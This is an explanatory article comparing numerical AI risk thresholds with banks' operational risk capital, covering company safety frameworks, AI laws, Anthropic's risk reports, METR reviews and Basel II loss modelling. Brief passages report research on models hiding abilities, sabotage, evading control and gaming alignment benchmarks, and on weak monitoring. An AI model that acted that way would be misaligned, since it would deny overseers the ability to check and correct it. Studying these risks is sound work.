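# Can catastrophic AI risk thresholds be quantified like operational risk capital?

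## What do AI risk thresholds and operational risk capital measure?

An AI risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely an AI system may be to cause harm of a given severity. Operational risk capital is the funds a bank must have to absorb losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and human error. Setting either number requires estimating how often very large, very rare losses occur.

From the mid-2000s, regulators let banks calculate operational risk capital with their own statistical models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, later replaced those models with a simple formula. Some researchers and policymakers now want developers of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, to state in numbers how much risk of a rare, severe failure they will accept. The banks' experience is one of the few long records of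 firms trying to do something similar under a regulator's supervision.

### Risk and the thresholds that stand in for it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, although in everyday speech the word often means only likelihood. A 1% yearly chance of a failure is a minor concern if the failure causes an afternoon's outage, but intolerable if it kills thousands of people.

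A risk threshold therefore needs values for both likelihood and severity. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template with two unspecified values, X and Y: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

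Even with both values filled in, a limit means little without a defined scope. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. Overall strictness hardly changed, because the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million, but a reader who saw only the figures 30 and 100 would think the rule had become three times looser. A limit also needs a suitable period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but they note that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, which a one-year limit would miss.

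A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a company, regulator or society has decided to accept, and a risk threshold turns that decision into a limit an engineer can check. Many writers use "risk tolerance" to mean a risk threshold, but it is more useful to distinguish the two.

AI developers mostly check capability thresholds instead, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. Meta, for example, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could matter if someone used a model to develop a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, Google and OpenAI, describes such thresholds as the first of two checks in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model crosses one, the developer then has to judge whether its safeguards make training or release acceptable.

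Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's biology skills in a laboratory or with an exam, but can't test how many people want to build a weapon or how well hospitals and police would respond. Leaving out those outside factors is also the method's weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and that developers find it harder to justify and calibrate their safeguards without a link to concrete harm scenarios. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold set without regard to likelihood may also be too restrictive, since malicious actors may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

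A compute threshold, which is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, is even further from actual harm. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in a class it calls "systemic risk", and puts heavier duties on their developers. Anyone can forecast a model's training compute before training starts. But it is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

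### Operational risk and what capital is for

A bank loses money when borrowers do not repay (credit risk) and when prices move against it (market risk). It also loses money when a clerk or trader does something wrong or a computer fails. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the part of its rulebook now in force, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the measure of a bank's size used in the capital rules. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes poor strategy and damage to reputation.

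Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is the classic case. One employee in Singapore, Nick Leeson, destroyed it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Leeson had permission to trade between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges in a way his managers thought carried little risk, but for two and a half years he also took large positions without permission. He controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, so he could hide his losses in secret accounts. At the end of 1994 the hidden losses exceeded £200 million, against group capital of about £350 million. Two months later they had reached £827 million, and closing all the positions brought the total to £927 million. The Dutch bank ING bought what was left for £1, according to City AM's *The collapse of Barings Bank* (2026).

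In January 2008, Société Générale disclosed a larger loss, about $7 billion, caused by a similar trader. Reuters' *SocGen reels from record 7 billion U.S. dollar rogue trader fraud* reports that the chairman, Daniel Bouton, insisted that the bank's risk management was not at fault and that this was "a purely operational fraud". The Basel rules count fraud by an employee as an operational loss whether or not better management would have caught it. Société Générale survived and announced plans to raise €5.5 billion of new capital.

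Lawsuits and fines can cost a bank as much as rogue traders do, or more. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, cite a $25 billion settlement between US states and five large mortgage servicers. They also cite penalties for the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, which had reached $5.8 billion when they wrote. They observe that a bank can end its market risk by closing a position and its credit risk by selling the loan, but it has no clean way to get rid of operational risk, which is part of everything the bank does. Nor can it cap the exposure in advance, and each new rogue trading case changes the estimate of how much a trader could lose. This observation carries over to AI rather well.

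All these sums are the bank's own losses. They include the LIBOR penalties because banks paid them, but they include the harm to customers only to the extent that a court or regulator made the banks pay for it. AI risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues use the term, concern deaths, economic damage and disruption to society, not the AI company's own losses.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses first, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Depositors and other lenders are protected until it runs out. At Barings, hidden losses were smaller than the bank's capital at the end of 1994 but more than twice its capital by late February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if someone had found the losses at the end of 1994.

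The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains how much capital a bank should hold against losses on loans, and the same reasoning applies to other kinds of loss. A bank expects some losses every year and covers them through its prices and provisions. Capital covers losses above the expected level. In the worst imaginable year a bank would lose everything it had lent, but holding capital against such an unlikely event would tie up money that could be put to use elsewhere. Supervisors therefore choose a small probability and require enough capital that losses will exceed it only that often. They chose 0.1% a year, or once in a thousand years on average. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the former rules for banks that used their own models, required a comparable standard for operational risk.

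The Basel Committee explained that it chose such a strict standard partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates, so the 0.1% does not simply measure how many bank failures society will tolerate.

### One curve, read in two directions

An exceedance curve plots each size of loss against the chance that a year's losses will exceed it. The curve falls as the losses grow. Here are five points from an invented one, for a single firm:

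| Loss in one year | Chance that the year's losses exceed it |
|---|---|
| €10 million | 50% |
| €100 million | 10% |
| €500 million | 1% |
| €2 billion | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| €10 billion | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If *L* is the loss in a year, the curve is *S*(*x*) = P(*L* > *x*), the probability that *L* is larger than *x*.

A bank supervisor starts in the right-hand column, with the probability fixed at 0.1%, and finds the loss *x* for which *S*(*x*) = 0.001. Here that loss, called the 99.9% quantile, is €2 billion. If the firm loses €50 million in an average year and can show that it already covers this in the ordinary course of business, it needs capital for the remaining €1.95 billion.

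Someone who sets a risk threshold starts with a severity, in the left-hand column of the table. Suppose a regulator decides that a loss above €10 billion is a catastrophe and that its chance must not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. The next step is to find *S*(€10 billion). The table gives 1 in 10,000, so the firm exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. It must either stop or add safeguards and estimate again.

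Capital pays for a loss after it happens, whereas a risk threshold is meant to prevent the loss by stopping or changing an activity while its estimated risk is too high.

Safety regulators use the same sort of curve, called an F/N diagram, for deaths instead of euros. It plots a number of deaths *N* against the yearly frequency *F* of events that kill at least that many people. The F/N diagram counts single events, while the bank's curve adds up a whole year's losses, but the difference is small for very rare disasters. Regulators can set very different limits on how often the same number of deaths may occur. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

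The direction of reading matters most at the far end of the curve. If only the last row of the invented firm's table changes, from 0.01% to 0.05%, the 99.9% quantile is still €2 billion because the row above is unchanged, but a catastrophe is five times as likely. A capital requirement set at this quantile does not depend on how bad the worst year in a thousand is, whereas a limit on catastrophe concerns only that year.

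Developers have so far been more willing to specify severity than probability. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a fairly precise definition of severity, but the framework attaches no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on a criterion for stating risk tolerance at least partly in probabilities.

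### Total risk and added risk

A bank's operational risk capital covers all the operational losses it may suffer in a year, whatever their cause. A limit on AI risk can cover only the risk that a developer's own model adds, which the literature calls "marginal risk". Criminals attacked computer networks before chatbots existed, for example, so a developer may want to answer only for the increase. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to use marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

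A limit on the risk each model adds can still let the total risk build up. Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1%, and a rule lets each new model add no more than 0.1 percentage points. If ten models each add 0.09 points, they all pass, but the yearly chance rises to 1.9%. A 1.5% limit on the total would have stopped the sixth model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can rise undetected across the whole industry when the point of comparison keeps shifting.

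Developers do not agree on that point of comparison, or baseline. In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before accounting for safeguards. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, did not already make possible. Amazon and Microsoft assessed uplift, the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause harm when they have access to a model, compared with tools and information already available. When the baseline includes rival models, one company's dangerous model makes the next company's equally dangerous model look harmless. Converting uplift into added risk also requires estimates of how many people would use the added ability and how often they would succeed.

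There are reasons to use a moving baseline. A developer that holds to the standards of 2023 while its competitors do not may lose ground to them without making anyone safer, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. But a moving baseline creates a perverse incentive. Koessler and colleagues observe that if companies may count the systems they expect from their competitors as part of the background, each can behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. A single company can control only the risk its own models add, so limiting the total risk requires someone with authority over all the companies.

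## What numerical limits have AI developers and lawmakers set?

Companies and legislatures have specified how many deaths or how many dollars in losses count as a catastrophe, and companies have also set numerical thresholds for test results. None of the frameworks and laws below sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it measures and controls severe risks, with thresholds at which those risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. According to a UK government press release, a company that could not keep risk below its thresholds would, in the most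 extreme circumstances, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The text let the companies define their thresholds by estimates of risk, a model's capabilities, the safeguards around it or the setting in which people use it, so they did not have to estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues, who quote the passage, observed soon after the summit that companies were mostly choosing capabilities, and that nobody knew whether the resulting thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

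At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that this would include agreeing when "model capabilities" could pose severe risks without safeguards, so governments too were thinking about thresholds at least partly in terms of capabilities.

### The numbers in company frameworks

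A number in a company framework can be a severity floor (the smallest harm the company counts as catastrophic), a test score, or a probability of harm.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest with test scores. Its framework of August 2025 requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It also requires that the model lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

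The 1 in 20 figure is only the probability that the model answers a question it should have refused. Someone who rephrases a question twenty times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Like a capability threshold, the xAI test leaves out how many people would ask and what obstacles they would face after getting an answer.

Other figures measure how much a model would speed up AI research. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set its highest threshold for AI research at a model that could achieve two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic has since changed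 this threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new version.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar figure. Its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement includes a case in which a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. These numerical capability thresholds may well be good warning signs, but a lab could cross one without anyone having estimated the chance of a disaster.

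OpenAI's Astra model has already crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold meant that OpenAI had to have stronger safeguards. The company did not need to estimate how many attacks would follow, or how much damage they would do, to establish that Astra had crossed it.

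Google DeepMind and Meta define their main thresholds in words. For cyberattacks and weapons, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to the additional expected harm a model would cause at a severe scale. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so this wording comes close to a risk threshold, but the framework gives no figure for the harm or the probability. In its 2025 framework, Meta's test is whether a model would uniquely enable one of the company's catastrophe scenarios. If it would, and safeguards cannot fix this, Meta says it will stop development.

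A threshold's effect also depends on what the company must do after crossing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly defended both changes, and Mowshowitz summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable for a company that expects its own estimates to be wrong, but a risk tolerance that the company can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient does little to constrain it.

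### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 evaluation by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It gave OpenAI 10% for stating its risk tolerance partly in probabilities. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

On risk tolerance, the evaluators looked for the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. No company's score reached 25%. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition, numerical or not, that an outsider could measure. The evaluators want an explicit tolerance for two reasons. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see that level. And if the company later relaxes its standards, there is no earlier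 figure to compare with.

The evaluators also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would reach 75% on governance (who decides, who checks, who reports to the board) but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance and was the lowest of the four areas. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are still being developed. That seems right, and it suggests that lack of effort is not the only reason for the low scores on tolerance.

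The evaluators based these marks on criteria from a risk management proposal that three of them helped write and that calls for quantitative tolerances. A company that thinks such tolerances are premature will score badly for that reason alone. The evaluators also graded what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do.

### What the laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as breaking one. This gives companies some reason to stay vague, because a promise to "keep risk at acceptable levels" is much harder to break than a numerical limit, such as "no more than a 1 in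 10,000 chance a year", which a prosecutor could use against them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee it.

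Both laws, like the OpenAI and xAI frameworks, put a figure on severity and a phrase on likelihood:

| Text | Harm that counts | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| xAI framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" risk |
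| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" risk |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk |

The severity floors differ widely. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under California's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's. If someone added a probability limit, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be much harder to meet with a floor of 50 casualties than with one of several thousand.

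Lawyers are familiar with the phrases in the right-hand column, and courts can interpret them case by case. The phrases are less useful to an engineer deciding whether to start a training run. One court might find a 1% risk immaterial while another finds a 0.01% risk unreasonable, depending on the harm and the cost of preventing it.

The European Union comes closest to asking for a probability. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for each danger, with at least one tier above the level their current model has reached. They must base the tiers on model capabilities and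 may add estimates of risk.

The signatory then sets its own criteria for whether the risk in each tier is acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code also requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". A signatory may also give percentages and sums in euros, but the Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable percentage.

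### "Low", "very low" and "unlikely"

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July 2026, reaches its conclusion about risk in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the dangers the report considers: a model acting against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting (misalignment), the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

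The misalignment chapter is the most formal. Anthropic builds its case from eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that models are "unlikely" to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. A third is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

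This structure resembles a probability calculation, so a reader can try putting numbers on it. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards work 55% to 75% of the time. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards also fail is then between 0.25% (1% × 25%) and 4.5% (10% × 45%). The high figure is eighteen times the low one, even though the calculation combines only two claims with fairly modest ranges. Most people would call 0.25% low, but fewer would call 4.5% low when the harm is a catastrophe.

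Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's rating in a later assessment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". These ratings indicate that the risk increased, but it could have grown by half or tenfold.

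A company may also change a rating after finding a fault in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards. According to a security blog's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its earlier assessment had assumed that a safeguard was fully on when it was partly switched off, and a percentage based on that assumption would also have been wrong.

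METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

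The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' agreement with the rating offers limited reassurance because it depends on the models' limitations, which Anthropic is working to remove. METR also doubted that a riskier model would have received a worse rating, which is a reason to trust this one less.

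METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had much wider access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two organisations can therefore agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though the threshold is supposed to be easier to check.

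OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Developers usually argue that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that controls would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. Anthropic's eight claims use all three arguments, and METR found the argument about lack of ability the most convincing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

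Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It includes one precise figure: a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure is a useful measure of how well a control works, and an outsider with access could test it. To estimate risk from it, OpenAI would also need to know how often a halt would be necessary, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds.

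Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much of this yet. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks talk of auditing safety commitments is premature given the state of the science, since companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could show to be false.

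### The case for numbers, and the case against

Anyone who releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not they write it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon. Their main argument for risk thresholds is that such thresholds directly concern harm to society. A capability threshold may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless, or miss a harmful one.

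Koessler and colleagues also argue that numbers make it possible to compare risks. If a company measures the risks from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. With separate capability thresholds, it may be strict about one danger and lax about the other without noticing. They admit that risk estimates alone would give this benefit. With a threshold, the company also says beforehand what it will do if the estimate is too high.

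A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Setting a risk threshold in advance removes that incentive, but it gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk instead. A regulator who sets a risk threshold can also let the company choose its safeguards, which is sensible because the best safeguards may be obsolete within a year. However, the regulator then needs enough expertise to check the company's risk estimates and may have to produce its own.

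The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues add that no single organisation has all the relevant information, a difficulty that would remain even with better science. The company knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while governments have the intelligence on who wants to attack, how capable those attackers are and where society is vulnerable.

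Another objection compares AI to electricity, which has so many uses that it would be absurd to hold the power company responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept this in part. Courts face the same problem and solve it by setting a limit on how far responsibility extends. Koessler and colleagues would apply risk thresholds mainly where a single event could cause large-scale harm and where no other company that built a product on the model could be held responsible instead.

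Setting a numerical limit requires deciding how much a life is worth, how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be when little is certain. Shipping regulators worked out how much economic benefit other industries bring for each death they cause. They borrowed a ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a basic scientific discovery. They also argue that companies already make these choices implicitly every time they release a model. This is a good argument for discussing risk tolerance openly, but it doesn't improve the estimates.

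Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Developers would rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. If a risk estimate exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. Risk thresholds could have more influence on decisions as estimates improved.

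The weakness of this advice is that it allows a company to leave a capability threshold unchanged even after finding that the threshold fails to keep the estimated risk acceptable. The company can do this if the capability is very useful or if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate, and an AI company will nearly always be able to find such reasons.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the proposal behind the December 2025 evaluation, would leave developers less discretion. A developer would commit to an explicit risk tolerance that it must not exceed, eventually expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity. Until that is feasible, it could describe the harm in words and quantify only its probability. In the paper's example, the chance that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) helps someone damage critical infrastructure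 must not exceed 10% a year.

The 10% annual figure is only an illustration, but the choice of number matters. If the years are independent, a 10% chance each year means a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years. "Damage" could also mean either a local power cut or the collapse of a national grid.

Staff cannot directly check a yearly probability from day to day, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two indicators that staff can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as the model's success on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how often containment holds. For a given risk tolerance, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator. If the model reaches the risk level and the safeguards fall short, development stops until they improve.

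Both papers argue that regulators should ideally set the tolerance, but that companies should start before regulators do. If a model exceeds the limit, Campos and colleagues would halt the work, while Koessler and colleagues would, at least for now, treat this as one consideration among several.

A halt based on a failed safeguard test still depends on a risk estimate. The test looks firmer because anyone with access can repeat it, but someone must first decide which score on the hacking tasks, with which safeguards, corresponds to a 10% chance of damage. Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys to ask experts which task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malicious software in a large American company by 10 percentage points. The experts' answers are still subject to the uncertainty that made Koessler and colleagues cautious.

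## How did banks calculate capital for rare operational losses?

Bank regulators set the probability at 0.1% a year and let the more sophisticated banks calculate the corresponding size of loss. Basel II, the capital standard that the Basel Committee agreed in 2004, introduced this approach. Before then, banks had no separate capital requirement for operational risk.

### Why Basel II added a charge

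The Basel Committee's first capital standard, from 1988, was crude, but the capital it required against bad loans left a cushion that could also absorb other losses. Matching capital more closely to credit risk, as the Committee later set out to do, was likely to shrink that cushion. *Operational Risk* (2001) therefore proposed a separate capital charge for operational risk. The Committee also believed that outsourcing, complex financial products and reliance on fast-changing technology were making risks other than credit and market risk more important.

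Nobody had good data on how large the charge should be. In a small sample of banks that already made internal estimates, operational risk accounted for 20% of capital on average. Using that share, the Committee provisionally proposed that a bank on the simplest method should hold about 30% of its gross income, which is interest earned less interest paid, plus fees and other income, before deducting running costs. It warned readers to treat the figure with caution, and by 2004 it had halved it to 15%.

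Basel II, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), gave banks three options. Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank held 15% of its average annual gross income over the previous three years. The 2004 Standardised Approach, which differs from the current formula of that name, split the bank into eight business lines and applied different percentages to their income, including 12% for retail banking, 15% for commercial banking, and 18% for trading and sales. A bank with annual gross income of €6 billion from retail banking and €4 billion from trading would need €1.5 billion in capital under the first option and €1.44 billion under the second.

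Both formulas use gross income as a rough proxy for operational risk, just as the EU's AI Act uses training compute as a rough proxy for danger. A bank that doubled its spending on fraud controls would have to hold the same capital as before, and a bank whose income collapsed after a scandal would have to hold less.

The third option, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank calculate its capital requirement with its own model if its supervisor approved. The Committee hoped this would reward better risk management in two ways. In 2001 it planned to set capital charges so that a typical bank would need less capital each time it moved to a more advanced method. A bank that then improved its controls could expect its own model to give a lower figure. Chapelle, Crama and colleagues estimated in *Basel II and Operational Risk* (2004) that active management of operational risk could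 save banks substantial amounts, but how much depended heavily on how they calibrated the loss model.

Ames and colleagues explain that US regulators required the largest banks to use the AMA, although the Basel rules did not.

The Committee was at first wary of giving banks so much freedom. In 2001 it favoured a halfway method in which banks would estimate their average losses and regulators would set the multipliers that turned those averages into capital. It did not expect banks' own loss distributions to be acceptable at the outset, because different methods could give different answers and few banks seemed to have enough data. In its 2004 text, the Committee dropped the halfway method and prescribed no model, on the grounds that the techniques were still evolving. In the same text, it refused to let banks set capital with their own full models of credit risk, citing concerns about reliability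 and comparability. This seems backwards, because banks had far more data on bad loans than on rogue traders.

### What an AMA model had to include

To qualify, a bank needed an independent operational risk team, active board oversight, and regular reviews by auditors. It also had to use the model in its daily management, not only to calculate regulatory capital. The model had to draw on internal losses, external losses, scenario analysis, and business environment and control factors, and its result had to meet the 99.9% standard.

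Internal loss data are the bank's own records of its losses. The rules called for at least five years of them, or three when a bank first adopted the AMA, and suggested €10,000 as a possible minimum size for recording a loss. These records reflect the bank's own business, but they rarely contain a loss large enough to threaten the bank. A bank that suffers such a loss may fail, as Barings did, before it can include the loss in a model.

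Banks filled some of that gap with external losses, which they could take from press reports or a data-sharing consortium. Press reports explained what happened but missed the losses that firms kept quiet. The largest consortium, ORX, had 65 member firms in 20 countries by 2015 and a database of some 350,000 losses, each above €20,000. Its data were far more complete because members had to report every such loss, but ORX removed details that could identify the bank. A bank could see that a competitor had lost a huge sum in a certain business line without learning why. Ames and colleagues note that the LIBOR penalties could largely determine the capital of banks that had never helped to set LIBOR, because those banks couldn't identify the penalties in the data and argue that they were irrelevant.

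In scenario analysis, managers and risk experts estimate severe losses that could plausibly happen, whether or not they ever have. The Basel Committee also wanted banks to use scenarios to consider several large losses happening at once, and to compare the experts' estimates with actual losses over time.

Business environment and control factors describe how well the bank protects itself now. They include checks on new staff, limits on who can access a computer system, and recordings of sales calls. Past losses provide little information about a control that the bank installed last month, so these factors were supposed to make the model respond quickly when controls got better or worse.

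They were also the most direct way for an AMA model to reward good management, but in the United States they mostly failed to do so. Ames and colleagues report a widespread belief among banks that US regulators would let scenarios and control factors raise capital but never lower it. The regulators feared that banks would overrate their own controls to save money. That concern was reasonable, and it applies equally to an AI developer that rates its own safeguards. But the regulators' approach meant that a bank could spend heavily on prevention without lowering its capital requirement.

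The rules let each bank decide how much weight to give each input, provided it could justify the choice. A bank with many recorded losses might rely on those, while one with few recorded losses and a heavy tail (a relatively high chance of enormous losses) might rely more on scenarios.

### The loss distribution approach, step by step

The loss distribution approach is the most widely used kind of AMA model, according to *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016). It came from insurance, where actuaries had studied similar problems since Filip Lundberg's work of 1903. An insurer does not know how many claims it will receive next year or how large each will be, so it models the number and size separately and then combines them.

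Banks first sorted their losses into cells, each combining a business line with an event type. Basel II listed eight business lines and seven event types, such as internal fraud, damage to physical assets and system failures, which gives 56 possible cells. Many cells would be nearly empty, so US banks often started with the seven event types and divided them further only where they had enough data. Sorting also required judgement, since a loss such as one from rigging LIBOR could count as internal fraud or as an improper business practice. The choice mattered because one huge loss might greatly change the result in one cell but have little effect in another.

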